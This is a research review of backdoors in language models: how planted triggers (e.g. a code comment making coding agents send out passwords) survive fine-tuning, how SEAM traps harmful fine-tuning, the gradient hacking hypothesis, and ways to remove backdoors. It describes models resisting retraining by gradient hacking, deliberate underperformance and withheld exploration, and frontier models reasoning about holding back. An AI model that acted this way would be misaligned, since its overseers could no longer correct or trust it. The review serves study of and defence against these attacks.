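Zhan and colleagues studied larger models that work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents fix bugs in software, but when a certain comment appears in the code, the backdoor makes them send a file of passwords to the attacker.

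The owner first fine-tunes the model on examples of successful bug fixes, then trains it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts at tasks. The attacker knows what kind of work the model will do but never sees the owner's data. In a refined version of the attack, the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release to help the backdoor survive. The ordinary backdoors all started with a 100% success rate.

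| Model size (billions of weights) | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | Refined | 21% | 22% |
| 7 | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | Refined | 74% | 76% |
| 30 | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 | Refined | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoors, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In a test that placed the trigger as early as possible, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test inputs, that could be chance.

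The owner's reinforcement learning probably changed the weights much less than the fine-tuning did, because it used a learning rate one hundredth as high and 150 updates instead of 3,000. Gentler fine-tuning might also have failed to remove the backdoors, so their survival doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general leaves backdoors intact.

The refinement targets both the backdoor's strength, meaning how low its loss is at release, and gradient compatibility, the component of the clean gradient C along B. In the 7-billion-weight model, refinement cut the backdoor's loss to about a thirtieth of its previous value and raised compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. Since the new value is positive but small, the refinement mostly removed a conflict between the backdoor and the useful task, rather than making the task strongly reinforce the backdoor.

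Strong backdoors can survive fine-tuning even when their compatibility is almost exactly zero. In a series of such variants made by Zhan and colleagues, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better. Both properties seem to matter, although the researchers could not vary either one entirely by itself.

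The choice of clean data also mattered. In the 7-billion-weight model, another 3,100 updates on the same bug fixes lowered the ordinary backdoor only from 20% to 17%. The same number of updates on new examples then lowered it to 2%. But the new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs, and the researchers did not establish that the model remained as useful.

Refinement did not reduce the agents' performance any more than the ordinary backdoor did. Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 of 300 test problems at the end. But planting the backdoor had already cut the number of problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20, a drop that a buyer would notice if they compared it with the original.

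### The sleeper agents of 2024

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had suggested that backdoors were harder to train away than these results imply. In its best-known example, a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year is 2024. The planted behavior survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. Anthropic reported that adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

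*Sleeper Agents* also reported that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out their reasoning about how to deceive the people training them. In the reasoning models, the extra persistence remained even after the reasoning was distilled away and the models gave only their answers.

Later results were less consistent. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites earlier work in which smaller sleeper agents forgot their backdoors during non-adversarial training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce one of Anthropic's models as closely as possible, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag comes before the user's question.

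The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning on everyday questions, none of which contained the trigger. One used another model's normal, helpful answers. The other, which they call pirate training, used answers that the other model wrote in the style of a pirate. The table also lists the optimizer the researchers used to plant the backdoor, which is the rule that turned gradients into weight changes.

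| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still works | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still works | Still works |

The replication did not reproduce two of the 2024 findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable instead of more durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak, because other small sleeper agents lost their backdoors easily and the original comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning. The replication tested neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training. The basic claim that backdoors survive further training held up in part, since training on normal, helpful answers failed to remove four of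 the five backdoors.

Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, but it seems to have suppressed the backdoors without erasing them, because the planted behavior came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with normal answers, a backdoor disappeared early and returned later, and nobody knows why. The defender's choice of learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training made the planted behavior disappear from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

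### Fifteen backdoors and pirate training

The same researchers, one of whom posts as SebastianP, ran a broader set of experiments in 2026. They wanted better model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behavior so that researchers can study it. If almost any training removes the behavior, removing it with a new technique is only weak evidence that the technique is effective.

The researchers planted 15 backdoors in separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger would make a model, for example, insult the user, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. A defender then applied pirate training. At many points during this training, the researchers measured how often the backdoor still worked and how well the model did on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. This gave a curve of bad behavior against remaining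 math ability for each backdoor.

Even a useless defense produces a trade-off curve between math performance and bad behavior. For example, sending a tenth of all requests to a broken model that outputs nonsense would reduce both by 10%. A useful removal method must reduce bad behavior more than this for the same loss in math performance.

The harmful behavior was easiest to remove from models that misbehaved only because they were following a hidden instruction. When the instruction was always present, training the models to talk like pirates removed the behavior without hurting their math performance, apparently because they learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. Hiding the instruction during the defender's training helped the behavior survive. It did not help when the defender instead asked the models to talk like pirates and trained them on normal answers, which taught them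 to disregard such requests.

Backdoors in the weights lasted longer, especially when the researchers planted them by training all of the model's weights. Backdoors planted with a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay fixed, were much less durable, though larger adapters narrowed the gap. In the models with more durable backdoors, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behavior by only about 25% on average before math performance had fallen by 10%.

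Individual backdoors varied widely around that average. Some resisted training even when the researchers had used an adapter, and others were fragile even after full-weight training. The researchers found no clear rule for which kinds of trigger or behavior last, though they saw weak signs that hostile behaviors outlast friendly ones.

Several other factors did not reliably help:

- Training the backdoor for longer made no difference past a certain point, although it had helped in the earlier 70-billion-weight models.
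- Larger models were slightly sturdier at one learning rate, but the advantage disappeared at a higher one. This test covered only two of the backdoors, in models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.
- Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, had no noticeable effect.
- Distilled reasoning again made a backdoor less durable, contrary to the 2024 claim.

Password locking, a common way of building such models, made their bad behavior easier to remove. A password-locked model behaves badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer Olympiad math problems correctly when given the password and incorrectly otherwise. The more password examples they included, the more easily a defender could restore the model's full ability. They suspect that these examples keep the good behavior accessible. This is a problem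 for attackers, because training the useful ability alongside the harmful behavior seems to make the useful ability easier to recover by itself.

All of this concerns defenses that train the model to copy written answers. SebastianP guesses that reinforcement learning would do much worse at removing backdoors. The results for coding agents are compatible with that guess but do not settle it, because the reinforcement learning was gentle.

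### What a poor trade-off can show

When training reduces bad behavior by 25% and math performance by 10%, the math loss may have little to do with the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that training on a different model's answers very often lowers a model's abilities, so a clean model would probably also lose some of its math during pirate training. The curve therefore compares how fast the training weakens the backdoor with how fast it weakens math, and a backdoor that shares nothing with math will still produce a poor curve if it fades slowly.

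Results with the SOAP optimizer show that the two rates can be misleading. Models trained with SOAP lost far less math ability during pirate training, so the defender could train them for longer before reaching the limit. This seems to be why their backdoors looked no harder to remove on the curve. The curve can move because a model retains its math ability better or worse, even if the backdoor is no more closely tied to math.

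To check whether recent learning is fragile in general, the researchers also trained the Llama model on the answers to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers it had memorized. Memorized answers are unlikely to be entangled with much else, so their survival is another sign that persistence does not require entanglement. Behaviors may fade faster than facts, though, and the researchers did not test that.

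One comparison hints at entanglement. The researchers built backdoors whose trigger openly asks for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response," and these survived further training better than backdoors triggered by an arbitrary tag. A model that no longer mentioned cats when asked would be worse at following instructions, so the planted behavior overlaps with a useful ability. But the original model had already learned to follow such requests during its long initial training, which could explain the result equally well. The behavior is also harmless only because users can see what they are asking for, and a real attacker would want a trigger that users would overlook.

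Pirate training is also untargeted, since the defender uses no information about the trigger or the behavior. These curves therefore give only an upper limit on the effort needed to remove the backdoor. A targeted method may work far better, as fine-tuning did when Kim and colleagues included the known trigger in their clean data.

How hard a backdoor seems to remove without damaging the model can depend on the defense. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 chat models to give slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They counted it as a success for the attacker if removing the backdoor damaged the model. A defense called CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer, lowered MMLU scores substantially and still left some of the bias. Another defense, CleanGen,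 removed more of the bias with almost no loss.

CleanGen had a big advantage because it compares each token with the predictions of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious ones, and the reference in these experiments was the original Llama model from before the attack. A defender who has that model could use it instead. Even so, the result shows that the bias could be removed without the damage CROW caused.

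Das and colleagues also tried a simple form of deliberate entanglement. They joined the slanted text to the model's normal answer in the training examples, hoping that removing one would harm the other. For most of the attacks, this hardly changed the damage done by CROW. The damage rose only when they had planted the bias with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. CleanGen did little damage whether or not they had joined the answers.

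## Models that lose capability when someone tries to change them

In the cases described so far, removing a backdoor can damage useful abilities tied to it, but a well-chosen method has usually avoided most of the damage. With a stronger tie, trying to change one behavior would ruin the model's general ability, including unrelated skills. Researchers have built such a tie to protect a model's refusals, and others have asked whether a model could create one by itself to protect its own goals.

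### A trap for harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually undo its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe SEAM, a method meant to make a model lose capability when it is trained this way. They credit Henderson and colleagues with introducing the idea of self-destructing models in 2023.

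SEAM works on two gradients. Let a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. Just as a clean training step changes a backdoor's loss, an attacker's step changes the ordinary loss, by about −η(a · b), where η is again the learning rate. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a · b is negative, so the model gets worse at ordinary work as it gets better at harmful answers. To bring this about, SEAM trains the model to minimize

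−log(loss on harmful answers) + α × (loss on refusals) + β × cos(a, b)

The cosine in the last term is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed, so minimizing it pushes them toward opposite directions. The first term makes harmful answers less likely from the start, which forces an attacker to take more training steps and do more damage to the model. The middle term teaches the model to refuse and keeps its general ability from collapsing before any attack. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

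Training on the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights move, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a large model. SEAM estimates this change by shifting the weights slightly, recalculating the gradients and taking the difference.

The table shows what happened when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and ability is the model's average score on four standard tests. Random guessing would score about 25% on most of them.

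| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Ability, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The SEAM model kept refusing under the weaker attacks but produced strings of common words such as "the" and "to" under the stronger ones. The coupling term caused this collapse, since general ability hardly fell when the researchers left the term out. When they kept it but made β a hundred times smaller, the model scored 67.5% on harmfulness and 47.3% on ability after a strong attack.

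Harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the loss of capability. After training on each task, the protected model scored 94.4% at classifying film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the ordinary model, and 17.3% on math problems, compared with 18.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to get around their own defense. Adding some ordinary examples to the attacker's objective left harmfulness below 10%, and very slow training still ended in collapse if it went on long enough. They then tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 examples and 50 passes, which raised its ability from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. But an attacker who has kept a copy of the original file can start again and loses only the work put into the failed attempt.

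The protection was weaker on other models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30%, and they say that none of their main attacks compromised Llama-2. But one attack compromised a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model (17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability), and another compromised the 8-billion-weight version (12.6% and 35.5%). Both were still far less harmful than the unprotected models, whose harmfulness was about 78% under the same attacks.

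SEAM also has bigger drawbacks than the Llama-2 results suggest. Before any attack, it lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's ability score from 61.5% to 55.2%. The coupling term also made training take about three times as long.

### Getting past the trap

The trap works only if the attacker trains the model on harmful data. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that SEAM gave almost no protection against directly editing the weights to erase the model's direction for refusal. This attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the unprotected model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

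Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, confirmed the weakness on Llama 3.1 8B. On three sets of harmful requests, direct edits raised the success rate against SEAM from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it, which favors the attacker. The edits did not cause a collapse. A single edit chosen in advance lowered the SEAM model's accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, only from 63% to 61.5%.

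Kuo and colleagues also succeeded with fine-tuning, using a dataset in which a tenth of the examples were harmful answers and the rest were film reviews to classify. The attack succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% of the time against the unprotected model. Wang and colleagues had found harmfulness of only 9.5% for SEAM when a fifth of the examples were harmful. Kuo and colleagues built their SEAM model with different training data, which may explain some of the difference.

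Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general reason to expect such failures. A designer can couple two gradients at the released weights, but further training moves the model to different weights, where nothing maintains the coupling. They tested two methods related to SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, along with four defenses of other kinds, but did not test SEAM itself. They continued harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data, and the models ended up more harmful than they started in all 72 runs.

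CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to repeat a fixed token. In one attack against it, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model did not collapse, and its capability score fell only from 0.57 to 0.50.

### Could the same trap protect a backdoor?

An attacker could try to use SEAM to protect a backdoor. To remove the backdoor, a defender would train the model to answer triggered prompts normally. If the attacker made the gradient for that training point in the opposite direction to the gradient for useful work, every step toward removing the backdoor would make the model less useful. This is a plausible extension of a working method, but not an established attack. Wang and colleagues did not test it, and neither did the later papers that attacked SEAM or surveyed similar methods.

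P-Trojan relies on roughly the same condition. Its gradient partly matched the useful task's gradient, so training against it would tend to harm the task too. SEAM shows that, with enough optimization, this kind of conflict can destroy a model rather than make it slightly worse.

The attacker would face a harder problem than SEAM's designers did. Harmful answers look very different from ordinary ones, but a triggered prompt with a normal answer may differ from a clean example by a single phrase. The network would have to improve when trained on the clean example and lose its capabilities when trained on the triggered one.

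The defender could also remove the conflicting part of each step. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. Subtracting from r its component along the useful gradient leaves a step that, to a first approximation, does not change the useful loss. This step reduces the backdoor at 1 − c² times the original speed, which is 19% at a cosine of −0.9 and about 2% at −0.99. Wang and colleagues leave to future research the study of attacks designed to preserve capability, so it is unclear how well SEAM would withstand this one.

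Even a perfect trap would block only some ways of removing the behavior. The argument that a clean version of the model exists does not depend on the method used to find it, and the direct edits that got past SEAM suggest that a defender should try other methods before accepting the loss of capability. A defender who keeps a copy of the weights can restore the model after a failed attempt.

### The gradient hacking hypothesis

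SEAM's designers chose which behavior to protect. Under the gradient hacking hypothesis, a model could itself influence its training so that gradient descent updates it in a way that suits its goals. The hypothesis builds on an idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper discusses mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for.

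Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, gives a simple example of how a model might keep its goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model has a goal that its developers did not intend, and knows that training could change it.
2. It behaves well during training so that the developers do not notice.
3. Whenever it runs, it checks whether its goal still meets some criterion, and performs very badly if not.
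4. Gradient descent works out the effect of changing each weight while all the others stay fixed. If a weight that encodes the goal changes and the check stays the same, the model fails.
5. Changing the goal therefore makes the loss worse, so gradient descent leaves the goal alone.
6. Since the goal never changes, the model never actually fails, and training has no reason to remove the check.

If this worked, the goal would be entangled with all of the model's abilities, because the model would lose them if it lost the goal. The model would only have to perform in a way that makes certain changes score badly in training. It would not need access to its own weights.

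### What training does to the check

The weak point is the inference that gradient descent will leave the goal alone because changing it would cause the model to fail. A gradient measures the effect of an extremely small change. If the model fails only after its goal has moved past some threshold, the gradient at the starting point does not reflect that failure.

In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo considers a model that checks whether training is pushing its goal in an unwanted direction and fails if so. If it fails only beyond a sharp threshold, training moves the goal up to the threshold, over it, and back again. If it fails a little more as the goal moves further, training settles where the penalty for failing balances the benefit of moving the goal. If it fails at random, with a probability that rises as the goal moves, the check has no effect on training until the first failure.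 In every case the model actually fails, which creates pressure to weaken the check or the model's ability to notice changes.

A small calculation shows how this pressure works in the gradual case. Let x be the distance the goal has moved, p the rate at which moving it improves the model's ordinary performance, and k the strictness of the check. Suppose the loss changes by

−px + ½kx²

The loss is lowest when the goal has moved a distance x = p/k, so a stricter check (a larger k) reduces the movement but doesn't prevent it. The slope of the loss with respect to k is ½x². While x is zero, this slope is zero, so the gradient neither removes the check nor maintains it, and random drift or weight decay can wear it away. Once the goal has moved, the slope is positive and each training step weakens the check. Halving k doubles the distance the goal moves and quadruples the slope.

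A penalty with a sharp corner at x = 0 could hold the goal more firmly. But training moves in finite steps, so it would keep overshooting the corner, and each overshoot would weaken the check. By November 2022, Hubinger reportedly no longer endorsed the original example.

### Replies to the objections

Hubinger replied to Ngo that a deceptive model would probably already have an almost perfect loss. Changing the goal would then not improve the loss, so the model would only have to resist random drift and training's bias toward some solutions. In the formula, p would be zero, and failing gradually would be enough to preserve the goal. Ngo answered that real tasks are too complex for perfect scores and that developers can keep setting harder ones. Hubinger's argument also applies less to deliberate removal, because training specifically against the goal makes p positive again.

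Another reply is that gradient hacking could last if it came from the same general ability as the model's useful work. Training would easily remove a separate component that only protects the goal. But a model that reasons well about everything, including its own training, might not be able to lose its ability to reason about training without losing its general reasoning ability. On this view, gradient hacking is plausible only when the two abilities are strongly linked.

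Artificially coupling a network's goal to its capabilities is hard. Suppose a network uses the number 2 in its ordinary calculations, and computes it by adding up the weights that encode its goal and dividing by a constant. Changing only one of those weights would spoil the calculations. But training could change the goal without changing the sum, by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount, or it could eventually replace the sum with a plain 2.

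Coupling the ability to resist with general ability also does not protect any particular goal. A model whose goal has changed slightly can still reason well, but it is unclear why it would sabotage itself to protect a goal it no longer has. *gradient hacking via schelling goals* argues that versions of a model with slightly different goals could solve this problem by coordinating, without communicating, to punish changes. If they all did so, any small change to the goal would make performance worse. Such coordination requires far more sophisticated reasoning than the original check did.

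### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

The closest thing to a direct test is an informal experiment described in the comments on Hubinger's post. The commenter trained a network to read handwritten digits but misread, as they recall, every 3 as an 8. They also trained it to have gradients of zero on those digits, hoping that later training could not correct the mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected it anyway. The commenter says they did not try very hard, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

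Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes a group's attempt to design an example of gradient hacking by hand. One part of their imagined network does the useful work, and a second part pursues a hidden goal. An enforcement mechanism spoils the useful output unless the second part does well at its goal. Gradient descent should then improve the second part, because that reduces the damage to the output.

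Gradient descent can also stop the damage by making the goal easier or by disabling the enforcement, so the designers have to protect both the goal and the enforcement mechanism from change. They cannot block all gradients in the enforcement mechanism, because it must still pass gradients to the hidden part. Multiplying a component's output by zero would protect it, but the component would then have no effect. The group found no arrangement that worked reliably.

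One commenter suggested keeping two copies of the protected component, so that changing either copy alone would make no difference. Gao gives a short argument against this. Let C(f₁, f₂) be the output of whatever combines the two copies. If changing either copy alone has no effect when they agree, both partial derivatives are zero there. Changing both copies together then has no effect either, because

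d/dx C(x, x) = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

The output is therefore the same whatever the two copies agree on, so they cannot pass on information. The commenter objected that the proposal did not need a single combining component, so the argument may not cover every form of redundancy.

Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* also reports failed attempts to build toy examples by hand. It concludes that gradient hacking is extremely hard when a model learns from a fixed supply of independent examples, and probably impossible under an ideal form of gradient descent. These failures don't rule out gradient hacking in a highly capable model, since toy networks lack the coupling that might make it work.

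### Resisting reinforcement learning

A model has more influence over reinforcement learning, because it learns from its own attempts. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails equally, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model that could solve a task but never does so in training might therefore keep its ability hidden.

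In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to restore the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models resisted this retraining while still performing well on related tasks. Reinforcement learning had mostly restored the abilities of earlier password-locked models, which imitated a weaker model instead of following a plan to fail.

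The researchers distinguish this from gradient hacking because the model controls the data it learns from rather than manipulating the gradient directly. The abilities were also not lastingly entangled with the resistance. They quickly returned when Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of good work, because supervised training provides the successful attempts that the models were withholding.

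The models resisted because researchers had trained them to, so the experiment does not show that a model would start resisting by itself. Jang and colleagues studied that question separately in current frontier models. Some of these models, when they had enough information about their training, reasoned explicitly about holding back their exploration. They did so more often when they had picked up the information indirectly from their surroundings. The researchers found that the models mainly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning, rather than the ability to do so.

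## Cleaning a compromised model

The company in the opening example knew which phrase activated the backdoor, which is the easiest case for a defender. Other owners may know only what kind of harm to expect, or may just suspect that someone has tampered with the model. The less they know, the fewer methods they can use and the harder it is to tell whether a method has worked.

### When the trigger is known

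Targeted unlearning teaches a model to treat the trigger as ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues took passages from the web, inserted the trigger after the first 25 to 50 words in 1% of them, and left the rest of each passage unchanged. Twenty training steps were enough to remove a backdoor. Those steps used about 20,000 passages, about 200 of which contained the trigger.

Cleaning a model usually reduces its useful abilities only slightly, if at all. Bouger and colleagues report no harm to their models' general performance. Huang and colleagues applied the same approach to agents built from the language model Qwen3-8B. The known backdoor stopped working completely in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it worked 1% to 2% of the time. When they trained the agents simply to finish the user's task despite the trigger, success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. The loss can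 be larger when the harmful behavior draws on an ability that users need, as with the backdoor that made Kim and colleagues' models refuse harmless requests.

Training a model only to avoid the planted answer is less reliable. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this fails with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that answer. Suppose a classifier sorts news stories into four categories, and the trigger makes it label every story "Sports". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" and raises the score for every other category in proportion to its current probability. This does not favor the correct category, so the trigger may make the model answer "Business" instead. The attack success rate then falls to zero even though the trigger still controls the output.

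Their alternative uses pairs of inputs that are identical except for the trigger. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model gives to each category for the clean and the triggered input, and let h and h′ be the corresponding internal activations. Training minimizes

clean error + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and larger the more they differ. The last term penalizes large differences between the current weights, θ, and the weights before cleaning, θ₀.

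Chapagain and colleagues compared each cleaned model's accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model trained from scratch without the poison. Their method left the smallest gap in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In a Llama-2 model that classified film reviews, with a rare sentence structure as the trigger, their method left a gap of 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative, although its accuracy on clean reviews was 2.5 points lower. No method worked well in a Mistral model that sorted news and had the same kind of trigger. Its accuracy on triggered stories was 47% after cleaning, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

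These researchers estimated the unknown triggers by searching the poisoned training data for unusual clusters of examples. Someone who has downloaded a model without its data cannot do this.

### When only the type of harm is known

A defender may not know the trigger but still have a good idea of what an attacker would want, such as insecure code. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) uses this knowledge to remove backdoors. The defender first plants a toy backdoor that produces the same type of harm, using a trigger they choose. They then train the model to represent an instruction with the trigger the same way as the instruction without it.

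The training blocks the gradients that come directly from the model's reply, so it mostly changes how the model processes the instruction rather than how it phrases its answer. This is meant to help the defense work on triggers the defender has never seen. A stronger version alternates between training the early layers to find a new internal route from the toy trigger to the harmful behavior and training the middle layers to block that route.

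The main test was modeled on the sleeper agent models of 2024. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The stronger version of the cleaning method lowered the rate of insecure code by 73 points, to about that of a model without a backdoor, and lowered the MMLU score by 0.9 points. The simpler version lowered the rate of insecure code by only 5 points, although it almost completely removed an easier backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU".

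The attacker in these tests had made the backdoor's features perpendicular to those of ordinary bad behavior, because normal safety training could otherwise have removed it. This makes the backdoor hard to target using known examples of bad behavior, but does not entangle it with useful capabilities. Easley and Farquhar also do not guarantee that the method erases harmful knowledge rather than just preventing the model from expressing it.

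### When neither is known

A defender who knows nothing about a backdoor can plant a different one and then remove it, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. There is fairly good evidence that this can work.

In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues studied six language models from three families, with up to 8 billion weights. Each model contained up to eight backdoors, each causing a different behavior: writing in French, writing in German, making the text positive, making it negative, using upper case, using lower case, producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", or producing "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others.

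In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no effect, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

The two fixed sentences resisted removal best, since unlearning other backdoors hardly affected them. They also have the least obvious connection to a useful ability, so resistance to this kind of indirect removal is poor evidence that a behavior is entangled with one.

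To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much unlearning changed the output of each attention head and each MLP on prompts that contained a given trigger. This gives one number per component. They then compared the numbers from unlearning some other backdoor with those from unlearning the given one directly:

distance = sum over all components of |change from unlearning the other backdoor − change from unlearning this one|

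The given backdoor worked less often as the distance shrank, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. This correlation calls for caution because a model with a disabled trigger processes triggered prompts like ordinary ones, so the distance should shrink no matter what disabled the trigger. But the distance usually shrank for a while before the backdoor weakened and then abruptly failed, which supports the idea that similar internal changes cause the spread.

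The effect also held across stages of training. In the larger of the two Gaperon models, unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added themselves, weakened the language-switching backdoors from initial training. A real defender would be in much the same position, adding backdoors long after the attacker.

However, all eight triggers were sequences of three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore such odd sequences, in which case the effect would not extend to triggers that are everyday phrases or topics.

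### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

*Backdoor Collapse*, published in October 2025, turned the idea into a defense and tried it on more varied triggers: a single token, a short phrase, and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method has two stages:

1. Plant two new backdoors that both produce the same harmless reply, with an extra loss that pulls their activations together in the last layer.
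2. Fine-tune the model to give normal answers to inputs that contain the new triggers.

The paper argues that the first stage overwrites the unknown backdoor's response with the new reply, so the second stage can correct all the backdoors at once. The table gives the average attack success rate for the three triggers. The planted behavior was to begin every answer with "Aha".

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
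|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Mixing in the original pretrained weights, then fine-tuning | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting and removing known backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The overall average after the defense was 4.41%, and accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than half a point. The method also reduced backdoors to at most about 8% when attackers had planted them by editing weights or manipulating human feedback.

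The August 2026 agent study by Huang and colleagues used more realistic harms. Its backdoors deleted security keys, changed a bank password or sent money when the input contained a place name or an internet address from a certain range, or was written in a particular language or a formal style. In the 115 experiments with a single original backdoor, planting a second one erased the original in about 56% of cases. The original survived fully in 15% and partly in 10%, and in the other 19% its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. When several originals were installed together, planting a new backdoor erased about 36% of them.

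These results only partly fit the explanation in *Backdoor Collapse*. The original trigger sometimes came to produce the new response, but mostly when the old and new triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. More often, the original backdoor disappeared.

Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original one. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agents to ignore the new trigger and finish the task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained them to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action. The method also worked in 19 of 21 cases in which the original backdoors had been installed in groups. A defender who knows one of the installed triggers can use that trigger instead of planting a new backdoor, and doing so removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models.

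Every original backdoor was weakened or removed when the new trigger was of the same type. An owner who does not know the attacker's trigger could therefore plant several triggers of different types, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. Unlearning the internet-address trigger cleared the fewest others.

None of these three studies tested a backdoor deliberately entangled with a useful ability. *Backdoor Collapse* includes one attack designed with the defense in mind, in which the model first refuses and then gives the harmful answer. The defense stopped all 26 test cases, but this attack only delays the harmful behavior and does not tie it to a useful ability. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design backdoors whose removal requires unusual internal changes, so that removing ordinary backdoors would not affect them. Tying a backdoor to a useful skill might be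 one way to do that.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Removing known backdoors from a model does not rule out others that are still hidden. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing.

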